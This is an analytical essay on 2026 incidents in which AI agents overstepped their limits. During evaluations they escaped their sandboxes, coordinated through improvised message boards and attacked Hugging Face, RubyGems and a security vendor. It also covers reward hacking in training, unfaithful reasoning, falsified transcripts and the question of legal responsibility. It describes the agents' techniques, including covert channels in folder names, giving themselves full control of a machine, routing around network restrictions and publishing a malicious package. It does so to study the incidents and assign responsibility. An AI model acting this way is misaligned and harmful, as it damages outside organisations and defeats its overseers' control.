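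OpenAI has moved towards this explanation. On its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which it has updated since July, the company says it first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem. It now attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies for hard tasks.

### What training had rewarded

A blocked task could also have triggered a habit learned in training. OpenAI reviewed records of the internal model's training runs and found that they had rewarded much the same behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself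 full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

The out-of-bounds probing that increased during training was especially frequent when the agent lacked tools or internet access it expected, so training had tied the probing to blocked tasks in particular. The 93% figure is therefore consistent with either a habit or a subgoal, because an agent that reached the board by reasoning and an agent that had learned to probe when stuck would both arrive there with an unsolved task.

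OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases, agents used improvised channels when that tool was switched off, and training rewarded this too. Over the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that another agent was not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July.

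This evidence comes from OpenAI alone, since Wijk and colleagues' review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. An experiment by Anthropic makes the explanation more credible. According to Financiarul, Anthropic gave a model tasks with known loopholes and repeatedly rewarded it for using them. The model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in a cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. So rewarding one kind of shortcut can encourage others. The model may have learned a habit of looking for loopholes, or it may have learned to give more weight to its score, in which case the attacks were still a means to a goal.

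The scoring of the July test may have mattered too. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors point out that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, and an honest attempt is certain to fail. If cheating works with probability *p*, it is worth *p*, so even a tiny chance makes it worth trying. With an extra penalty *c* for getting caught, cheating is worth p − (1 − p)c, and it pays only if:

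p > c/(1 + c)

If the penalty is as large as the reward, an agent can expect to gain from breaking the rules only if it is more likely than not to avoid the penalty. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the topics in its explanation of the incident. But a score can only tempt an agent that already cares about scores. ExploitGym was an evaluation, so its scores presumably did not change the model, and the agents must have learned to care about passing during training.

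The same act can come from both means-end reasoning and training. PHASEONE10841 took about seven hours to get from noticing that it could create folders on the package server to using their names as messages. Its reasoning records how it arrived at this means to its goal. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same server, and thought of asking them for help. Training may still explain why this idea occurred to it and why it was still looking for a way forward after seven hours instead of giving up. Once the board existed, a trained readiness to collaborate could bring agents in, while their beliefs about the scorer determined what they worked on.

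One could separate the two explanations by running the same model on the same impossible tasks and truthfully telling it that a correct flag is all it needs. If the agents then submitted their flags and left everything else alone, the attack was a means to passing. If they kept probing other systems, that would look more like a habit. Nobody has reported such a test. OpenAI has cut off access to the internal model, even for its own researchers, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it.

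### Agents that ended their own runs

Some of the board's experiments required an agent to risk its own run. On 9 July an agent volunteered to crash its own environment to see whether it would restart. The agent never reported back, its transcript ends right after the attempt, and the other agents told everyone not to repeat it. In later experiments agents tried to take down their own target programs, which would almost certainly have made those agents fail. One coordinator gave the go-ahead only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath".

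Agents that valued their continued operation above everything else would not have volunteered, but the volunteers were not a random sample. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and many of those thought they were already disqualified. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, then decided that its own prospects might be close to zero and wrote "Sacrifice rational". Another tried to delay the experiment by two hours and wrote of a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget. A third agent pressed the second to keep its promise, because the result could save hundreds of others. The second agent apparently agreed, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

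Agents that still expected to pass could be more careful. One had proposed leaving behind small scripts that, after its own run ended, would report to the board how the scorer worked. When its turn came, it considered a more ambitious version. It estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its submission, so it deleted the script minutes before it finished. Its run was about to end in any case, so the agent was protecting its result.

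Instrumental convergence allows for self-sacrifice when other agents share the same goal. That could explain why PHASEONE10841 handed its work to a successor with the same task. It does not explain why many volunteers helped agents with different tasks, because finding out how another agent could pass did not help them pass their own. These volunteers must have had some wider aim, such as helping their peers, which most likely came from training in collaboration. The evidence that their behavior came from a learned disposition is better than the evidence that it served a subgoal of the assigned task.

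The incident is weak evidence about whether the agents would have resisted people shutting them down. Many runs stopped together on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control probably ended them. They saw no sign that the agents had expected this, so the agents had no occasion to resist.

### A package that ran on fifteen systems

Anthropic disclosed a smaller incident on 30 July. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that an agent running Claude Mythos 5 was working through an evaluation when it found setup instructions that called for a nonexistent software package. The agent published a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security scanner, and the agent used credentials exposed there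 to get into a security vendor's infrastructure.

This case involved no message board or crowd of other agents, so this kind of spread does not require collaboration. The missing package looks like another blocked step that the agent tried to get past, and training that rewarded similar shortcuts could have contributed here too. Financiarul reports that Fortune counted over 100 incidents in which agents from major laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, but that total does not show how many had the same cause.

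In May and June, ordinary worms had also spread through software packages. SC Media reports that the first wave of this self-propagating malware, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, compromised more than 170 packages. The package from Anthropic's test apparently had no code for copying itself into others. It reached new machines only when someone or something installed it, and it could no longer reach them from PyPI once PyPI removed it. The credentials it had already exposed would have kept working until their owner changed them.

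## What investigators can and cannot establish

Most of what is publicly known about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies that ran the agents. The organisations the agents broke into had much less evidence. The usual methods for investigating malware work best when investigators have a file that contains the behaviour, and with agents there may be no such file.

### From code to purpose

An analyst who receives a suspicious file usually first checks its hash, a short string calculated from the file's exact contents, to see whether anyone has seen the same file before. The file's name may also be on record. For example, OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, lists a package called oaifetchgemugkejy as malicious code. The analyst then runs the file on an isolated machine to see what it changes, and converts its code into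 readable instructions. If the program adds itself to the items that start at login, the analyst can find the routine that does this, work out what triggers it and see which other parts depend on it.

Investigators can then infer design, because a working routine that handles its own errors and fits the rest of the program is very unlikely to be there by accident. Spafford could therefore say that the Morris worm's author wanted it to spread, and could argue from the worm's limits on copying itself that the overload was a mistake.

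To find out who wrote the code, analysts look for parts they recognise from other malware, servers and accounts used in other attacks, and working habits such as active hours, language and favourite tools. All of these can mislead, because programmers borrow code, attackers hijack other people's servers, and a careful attacker can imitate someone else's habits.

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan divide attribution into three levels: tactical (how the intrusion worked), operational (what the attackers were doing overall), and strategic (who was responsible and why). They treat attribution as a matter of degree and argue that the political stakes affect how far a government will go to attribute an attack.

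When investigators find out who ordered an attack by humans, they usually also learn why, because the people who ordered it had the reason for it. But they can identify the company that ran an AI agent and still not know why the agent acted.

### When no file contains the routine

The model's weights produced the agent's decision to create an account on OpenAI's package server on 26 June, and the agent did not need a program with a routine for creating accounts. An analyst cannot take weights apart into readable instructions and find the part that creates accounts. Agents also write scripts, which analysts can examine like any other code. A script shows what the agent was trying to do at that step, but often not why.

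Investigators therefore need other kinds of evidence, and different people hold them.

| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward traces, such as accounts, files and server logs | The victim, and other services the agent used | What happened, when and on which systems | Whether a person ordered it, and why |
| Transcript | The company running the agent | What the agent tried first, and what reasons it wrote down | Whether those were the real reasons |
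| System prompt and task | The company running the agent | Whether its instructions asked for the behaviour | How the agent read an ambiguous instruction |
| Scoring rules | The test's designers and the company running it | What would have earned a pass | What the agent believed would earn one |
| Training records | The model's developer | Whether training rewarded similar behaviour | Whether a habit was at work in this run |
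| The model itself, with its harness | The model's developer | Whether the behaviour changes when the task or instructions change | What happened in the original run |

In the July incident, OpenAI had all the records except the traces left at Hugging Face and a few other services. That made the inquiry easier once OpenAI was looking, but outsiders had to rely on the company for nearly all the evidence about motive. In other cases the records may be much more scattered. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on a rented machine, the model's developer has no transcript, and the only copy of the prompt may be on a disk that the criminal has wiped.

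Investigators need several of these items together. The real scoring rules alone don't explain the July break-in, since the agents could already have passed under them. The transcripts explain it by showing that the agents expected a check that apparently did not exist.

Outward traces can still be very detailed. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* reports that engineers at the startup Parse found nearly a million shortened web links that OpenAI's agents had created between 9 and 13 July. The engineers had been checking whether the agents had used Parse's service. The links contained small pieces of information that the agents chained together, for example to get past tests meant to keep out robots. Parse could reconstruct attempts to search Hugging Face's internal messages but could not tell whether they had worked. OpenAI said it had not yet reviewed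 the report but that the activity matched what it was already investigating.

### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. It had good reason to think so, but its evidence did not show who owned the agents. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Hugging Face's team noted that a human attacker could have found and used the same exploits and the main difference was speed. The speed suggests that software was choosing the steps, but a criminal who told a swarm of agents to steal from Hugging Face could have left the same traces.

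OpenAI did not recognise its own agents either. According to Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after the disclosure to ask whether OpenAI itself had been a victim.

OpenAI began the second investigation on 19 July, when it noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. During the investigation, it found Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that the two cases were probably related because they shared credentials, a hostname (the name of a particular machine) and an account.

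Matches like these are much stronger evidence than similar methods. Two unrelated attackers could easily have the same idea, but they are very unlikely to have the same long random password. A shared password is weaker evidence if it was already public, as 14 of the Hugging Face user credentials in this case were, because anyone could have picked it up. It therefore helps to have several kinds of match. An unrelated attacker might use the same exposed password, but would have no obvious reason to share a machine and an account as well.

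The matches showed that both investigations concerned the same intruder, but not whether an employee had ordered the break-in. To determine that, investigators need the prompts and transcripts. The ExploitGym instructions allowed only one way into each target program, which is strong evidence that no human ordered the attack on Hugging Face.

Some of the necessary evidence had existed for weeks. By 5 July, OpenAI's responders knew about the first message board and had kept a copy of the server's storage. However, OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

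### What the outside reviewers could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They could trace a message back to the moment its author decided to write it, which is rarely possible with human attackers. To check how complete their collection was, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

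Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's work, and some seemed to end early, so the reviewers estimated their coverage of what agents did on the board at a bit over 90%. OpenAI had not recorded a time for each action in the transcripts, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the times. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records.

How OpenAI chose the transcripts matters more for the question of origin. The company assembled the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of intrusion. It later added nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the message board, including some already in the first set. This is a sensible way to investigate the attack, but it leaves out agents that had equally hopeless tasks and never interacted with the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If most of those that got stuck gave up, investigators would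 want to know what was different about the rest.

The reviewers also could not query the internal model behind most of the attack, so they could read what it had done but not test what it would do in a slightly different situation. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data, though they describe the staff as cooperative. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. One redaction they note concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model, information that could help distinguish a habit from a subgoal.

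Finally, AI agents did much of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. It produced well over a thousand pages. The reviewers spot-checked what they could and found errors they had missed for some time.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for reading the transcripts because it had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' motives sound better than they were. They did not catch it lying, but doubt they would have noticed if it had. They also say, correctly, that people could not have read so much material in the time available. Having another company's model read at least a sample would have been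 a useful check.

These limits affect some conclusions much more than others. Matching records from two companies support the conclusion that agents attacked Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym. Estimates of the proportion of agents that joined for a particular reason rely largely on one model's summaries of what another instance had written.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real cause

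Even a complete and accurate transcript contains only the reasoning that the agent wrote down. Summerfield and colleagues pointed to models that used a hint without mentioning it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying case in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They trained a model on six sets of tasks in which a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The model learned to use the hint in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six sets it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

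If training has reinforced an agent's habit of probing its surroundings when it gets stuck, the agent may give a sensible reason for each probe in its written reasoning and never mention the habit. It would not have to be lying, since it might have no more insight into its training than people have into where their habits came from.

However, METR found in 2025 that written reasoning is much more reliable when the model needs it. When a clue was too complicated to use without written reasoning, the models almost always wrote that reasoning out. The July attack involved plans with many steps, so the transcripts are probably good evidence of how the agents carried them out. They are weaker evidence of why an agent first thought of looking outside its task, because that takes only one short step.

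The agents in July also seem to have made little effort to disguise their reasoning. This struck Wijk and colleagues because a scorer with full access to the transcripts could have read it. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were in the logs. The apparent lack of disguise makes deliberate deception in the reasoning less likely, but it doesn't help investigators identify causes that the agents never put into words.

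### A worked example

How far each kind of evidence should move an investigator can be put in numbers. Suppose there are two hypotheses about a break-in: either a person directed it (H), or an agent did it without anyone's direction (A). Bayes' rule says:

odds of H against A after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if H / probability of the evidence if A)

People have directed nearly all past break-ins, so the investigator might start with odds of 9 to 1 for H, or 90%. The investigator then finds behavior in the victim's logs that would be odd for a human attacker, such as great effort to obtain something worthless. Suppose these traces are six times as likely under A as under H. Suppose also that the developer later releases prompts and transcripts that contain no order to attack, and that these are a hundred times as likely under A.

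| Stage | Odds, H to A | Chance that a person directed it |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the evidence | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| After the outward traces | 9 to 6 | 60% |
| After the developer's records | 9 to 600 | about 1.5% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a victim who had only the outward traces could reason well and still wrongly think that a person was probably behind the attack. If the starting odds were 99 to 1 in favour of human direction, the same traces would leave its probability at 94%, and even adding the developer's records would lower it only to 14%.

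The factor of one hundred is the most debatable, because it depends on the developer being very unlikely to produce such records if an employee had ordered the attack. If the developer chose which records to release and nobody could check them, a factor of five might be more reasonable, which would put the chance of human direction at 23%. Independent reviewers are valuable partly because they make the factor of one hundred easier to defend.

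Multiplying the two factors also assumes the second piece of evidence is new. If a transcript shows only the odd behaviour the victim had already seen in its logs, counting that behaviour again would exaggerate the case for A.

Above all, the calculation does not distinguish between possible causes within A, such as a subgoal and a habit from training. If the traces are equally likely under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1, and collecting more such traces does not change the odds between them.

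### The packages on RubyGems

An attack in May 2026 is an example where outsiders have only the traces to work from. On 11 and 12 May, newly created accounts submitted over 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the public package library for the programming language Ruby. RubyGems closed registration for new users on 12 May and reopened it four days later.

At the time, Ruby Central, the non-profit behind RubyGems, called the event a coordinated spam campaign. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported a malicious attack on the library's engineers and staff. The most thorough analysis was Edwards (2026), *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, written for the security company Socket, which was tracking more than 100 of the packages. Edwards examined representative samples and found that their scripts fetched pages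 from the websites of three London councils, packed them into new gems and published those on RubyGems, where anyone could download them.

Edwards described the mechanism accurately but could not explain the purpose, because the council pages seemed to be public anyway. He considered spam, a trial version of a worm, a badly behaved scraper and a deliberate test of how to abuse a package library. He was more confident about the script's author. The script used a command that avoids errors with unusual characters, which he took as a sign of an experienced Ruby programmer. It also set the right permissions on a password file, which suggested that the author had tried the technique. He interpreted the three different access keys as a "compartmentalization strategy", meant to keep the others working if one was lost.

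These were reasonable inferences about a human author, but all three are much weaker if the author was a language model. A model has learned these conventions from code that thousands of programmers wrote, so competent code is weak evidence of the experience of whoever is behind it. The different keys may have belonged to accounts that different agents opened. One of Edwards's code samples contains a fourth key that is missing from his list, which fits this explanation slightly better than a careful division into three.

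Four months later, in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the packages to agents inside OpenAI. Theirs is the first-hand analysis of the case, based on the public packages and conversations with RubyGems and RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for new gems. (TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* wrongly credits the report to RubyGems.) Kitts and colleagues traced the first package to 5 May and found that agents had uploaded another 83 as late as 18 June.

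Some of the investigators' evidence is weak by itself. An AI-text detector classified the packages it was given as entirely machine-written, but human attackers also use AI to write code. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed it as the author. This suggests a link to OpenAI, but anyone who wanted to blame the company could have used the same label.

The overlap with another incident is harder to fake. Agents that OpenAI confirmed were its own had turned a German wiki into a message board. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the RubyGems agents accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents and used the same methods to retrieve them. For example, 1,397 packages mentioned r.jina.ai, a web address that the wiki agents had also used heavily. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison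 (2026) finds this overlap the most convincing part of the case. The timing strengthens it further, because the wiki incident became public only in September, and someone trying to frame OpenAI in May would have had to know about it months earlier.

This is ordinary attribution through working habits. It successfully identified a group of agents and the company running them, but it could not identify a motive. Kitts and colleagues say they do not know why the agents chose this strategy, because they do not have the agents' written reasoning.

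OpenAI confirmed the incident the same day. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey) quotes a spokesperson who said that the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". This helps explain something that had puzzled everyone in May, which was why the agents had put instructions in their packages that made RubyDoc.info's servers run code and fetch the council pages. If the agents could upload packages but could not visit the council websites themselves, this was a way round the restriction. The restriction was inside OpenAI, so nobody examining the packages could see it.

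Willison quotes a code comment in which one agent described its script as a "malicious crawler". In ordinary malware, an analyst might treat such a comment as close to a confession. Here it at least suggests that the agent could recognise how its method would look, even though the documents it was seeking were harmless. An agent can use a malicious method for a benign task, so OpenAI's statement does not contradict the researchers' description of an attack.

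The statement does not address the most serious allegation, that agents also tried on 12 May to steal other users' RubyGems keys through a previously unreported flaw. RubyGems confirmed to the researchers that the method could have worked under particular conditions. TechRadar quotes the researchers as saying that RubyGems had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw successfully, but that they could not rule it out. An agent that only wanted council calendars had no obvious need for other people's keys. It may have wanted more accounts to publish from, or may have been trying anything that looked like a way in. OpenAI's transcripts might show the reason, but the company has not published them.

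As far as the researchers knew, OpenAI had never told RubyGems that its agents were responsible. Willison suggests that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs or found it and chose not to say anything. OpenAI has since said that its wider review and notifying everyone affected will take months, which makes the first possibility more plausible but does not rule out the second. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI conferma*, RubyGems and OpenAI were still comparing data in September to work out what had happened.

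### What would have to be preserved

The first requirement is to keep the records before anyone knows that they will matter. Four months passed between the uploads to RubyGems and the public link to OpenAI, so a company that starts saving evidence only after an alarm may already have lost it. Routine storage should include:

- complete transcripts with a time for every action, in a place that the agents cannot write to, including those of agents that had the same tasks and behaved well
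- the exact prompts, harness, tools, credentials and time limits that each agent had
- the scoring code, along with anything the agent could read about how it would be scored
- the training tasks and rewards, and saved versions of the model from different points in training
- copies of any shared server or message board before someone cleans it up, and the victims' own logs from the same period

Versions of the model saved during training would be especially useful for identifying a habit. If investigators gave several versions the same blocked task and the probing appeared only after training had started to reward it, training would be the likely source. They could then check whether the later versions still probed when doing so had no benefit.

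A developer could make its records more credible by giving hashes of them to an outside body every day. Any later change to a transcript would be detectable, but the hashes would not prove that the developer had handed over every transcript.

Investigators also need to be able to run the model again. Prompts and transcripts will often be enough to decide whether a person ordered an attack, but to decide whether the attack was a subgoal or a habit, investigators have to change the situation and rerun the same model. This conflicts with safety, because OpenAI had good reasons to lock away a model that had broken into another company. But investigators could run a copy on isolated machines, with dummy versions of the servers it attacked.

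## Who answers for spreading that nobody ordered

Knowing which company ran an agent does not settle whether the company is responsible for what the agent did. The case against Robert Morris depended on what he had meant to do, and the rule it produced works well for worm authors but much less well for a developer that never wanted its agent to break in anywhere.

### What Morris had to intend

Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell when he released his worm. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and he received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He appealed, and in *United States v. Morris* (1991) the Second Circuit explained what a worm's author must have intended to be guilty.

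The law punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes damage or keeps others from using them, if the loss came to $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. The court accepted that the overload was a mistake, as Spafford had inferred from the code, but ruled against Morris because the prosecution only had to prove that he meant to get in. The 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the access. Congress had chosen the stricter word to protect people who got into someone else's files through "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" acts.

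This was easy to prove because he had designed the worm to enter machines where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords. Every break-in carried out a decision he had written into the code, even though he did not choose the machines one by one.

If nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, then OpenAI intended neither the access nor the damage, whereas Morris intended the access. A prosecutor would not have to prove that OpenAI intended damage, but would still have to prove that it intended the access. The legislative history that counted against Morris would help OpenAI here, because Congress meant to exclude careless access. OpenAI did tell its agents to break into software, but only into the test's target programs, which it had the right to attack.

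### Whether anyone is to blame

Legal and moral responsibility can differ, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias doubted that anyone deserves moral blame in cases like this. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), he argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. The maker or user of an ordinary machine usually meets these conditions. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so its maker may be unable to predict it, even in principle. Blaming the maker would then be unjust, and society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

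Matthias's argument is quite convincing for the particular things that OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI had trained the model to be tenacious, but nobody there planned the message board hidden in folder names, and nobody could have found that plan by reading the model's weights. People can still foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each instance. A haulage company that makes its drivers work 20-hour shifts can expect crashes, even if it can't say which drivers will crash. Similarly, a developer that trains an agent not to give up, and then gives it a task that may be impossible, can expect it to try things that nobody wanted. The argument therefore excuses the developer for failing to predict the folder names, but not for ignoring the general risk.

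Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon commits a war crime, its programmers can say they warned of the risk and the weapon made choices they had not programmed. The commanding officer can say the weapon chose its own target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

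Sparrow's argument is strongest when the people who build a machine and the people who use it can each blame the other. OpenAI had trained the model, chosen the test and run the agents, so it had no separate user to blame. Under the argument, a developer also seems to benefit from giving its agents more freedom and supervising them less. Sparrow could reasonably reply that a company is already at fault if it uses a machine nobody can answer for, but then the company is to blame after all.

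Other philosophers deny that the gap exists, or that it matters much. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard points out that holding someone responsible includes several practices, such as demanding an explanation, and that many still work when a machine does something unexpected. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would be so bad. Loris Degioanni, the technology chief of a security company, made a similar practical point to Live Science, saying that an agent's autonomy begins with the tasks, credentials and tools that people give it and ends at the guardrails they build.

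On this view, a developer that trained for tenacity has a lot to answer for. OpenAI chose the training and the tasks, switched off the cybersecurity filters, and left the agents a route to the internet. Running more agents than anyone can watch is also a choice, even if, as the lawyer Everett Lupton told Live Science, nobody can follow every action of an advanced agent.

These choices make the developer responsible for creating a risk, which is different from being responsible for a burglary. Most people would blame a careless driver less than someone who ran over a pedestrian on purpose, even if the injuries were the same. There may also be a real gap in responsibility when a developer took every reasonable precaution and an agent still broke in. Königs's second question is worth asking in that case. Someone can compensate the victim even if nobody deserves blame, as often happens after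 accidents.

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi proposes that everyone who contributed to a harmful outcome should, by default, share responsibility for it, whatever they intended, so that all of them have a reason to prevent the next one. The political theorist Iris Marion Young similarly argued that people whose actions contribute to a harmful system share a duty to change it. Shared responsibility suits AI companies, where different people train the model, design the test, set the passwords and respond to alerts. Other firms may also be involved, as when Meta blamed one of its own incidents on a misconfiguration by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for it.

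Responsibility shared so widely risks having little force. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, a spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But the shares need not be equal. The developer has the model, the transcripts and the training records, so it can do more than anyone else to prevent a repeat. It should bear most of the forward-looking responsibility for that reason, even if nobody there wanted an intrusion.

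### Computer-crime laws and the missing intent

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists five things a company suing under the CFAA has to prove: that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, did so without authorization or beyond it, thereby obtained information, did this on a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Hugging Face could probably prove the last four. The agents took private files and code from its servers, and an investigation and clean-up on that scale would easily cost more than $5,000. It would have more difficulty proving that the defendant accessed its computers intentionally.

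Other computer-crime laws raise the same problem. The legal scholar Orin Kerr noted that most laws against unauthorised access require the defendant to have known about both the access and the lack of authorisation. Congress has since rewritten the provision under which the jury convicted Morris. One offence in the later text, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, covers knowingly sending a program or command and thereby intentionally causing damage. Other offences cover damage caused recklessly or without any particular state of mind, but they still require intentional access.

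Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The Los Angeles Times article that quotes him, *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, also quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, who thinks it would be a stretch to say that the companies acted intentionally. Raj's doubt matters more in a CFAA case, because being reckless about damage cannot substitute for intending to get into a computer.

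A prosecutor could try to avoid the problem by attributing the agent's intent to the company. The agents in July meant to get into Hugging Face, in the sense that they planned it and kept trying until it worked. Stockopedia reported that Judge John Hinderaker asked "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" during a hearing in another case.

Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes an AI-enabled web browser called Comet. A user can tell Comet's Assistant to find something on Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome, and in March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court, which covers California, lifted the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarises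 the reasoning. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person. The court held that the Assistant was a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The court also applied the rule of lenity, which requires judges to read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's reading might have made ordinary users criminals.

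National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other areas of law, and that the result might differ for an agent that acts without a user's instruction or connects from its maker's own servers. Amazon tried again to block Perplexity, but the court rejected the attempt on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

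Perplexity won because a user was using its agent to access Amazon. In the Hugging Face case there was no outside user, and OpenAI was running the agents itself. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the person who used it, so the ruling could make it easier to show that OpenAI accessed the servers. But it makes it harder to attribute the agent's intention to OpenAI, because a tool has no intentions.

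Numbers might seem to offer another way to prove intent. Suppose each agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into an outside system. If the chances are independent, at least one of 30,000 agents will do so with a probability of:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 95%

A developer that knew this rate would be almost certain that a break-in was coming, and the law often treats near-certainty as intent. But courts are reluctant to do so when the near-certainty is statistical. A construction company may be almost certain that someone will eventually die on one of its sites, and we still do not say that it knowingly killed that person. The developer would also have to know the rate, and probably nobody did in July 2026.

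The authorities have shown little interest in applying the law more broadly. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau needs to pursue people who create these models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it should not punish people who lawfully built something that a criminal then took and changed. His first remark was about how to use the FBI's resources, so it is not evidence of how a court would rule. His second does not apply to the July attack, because no criminal had taken OpenAI's model. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law.

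State law may offer a better chance. On 29 September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on a California law that applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" someone else to access one. It also cites a law, in force since January 2026, that bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

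California's law is broader than the CFAA because it covers causing access. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the appeals court in the Amazon case thought this made no difference, because the question was still which person had accessed the site or caused the access. In LASST's case, that would most likely be OpenAI. The new law on autonomy removes an excuse, but LASST must still show that OpenAI had the knowledge the hacking law requires. It therefore seems to need its allegation, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. Even proof that OpenAI knew some agents had misbehaved would not show that it knew they would enter Hugging Face. LASST may also have to show that it can sue at all, because the servers the agents attacked belong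 to Hugging Face, whose chief executive has said he has no plans to sue.

### Carelessness, and what a developer could foresee

Negligence does not require intent. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused harm of a foreseeable kind. The Indian Express reports that legal experts expect most civil suits against AI companies to depend on proving negligence. Plaintiffs could include breached companies, their employees, or customers whose data an agent exposed. However, courts in many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which may be most of what a company loses when an agent breaks in and copies its files.

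US courts sometimes weigh precautions with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could expect to prevent:

B < P × L

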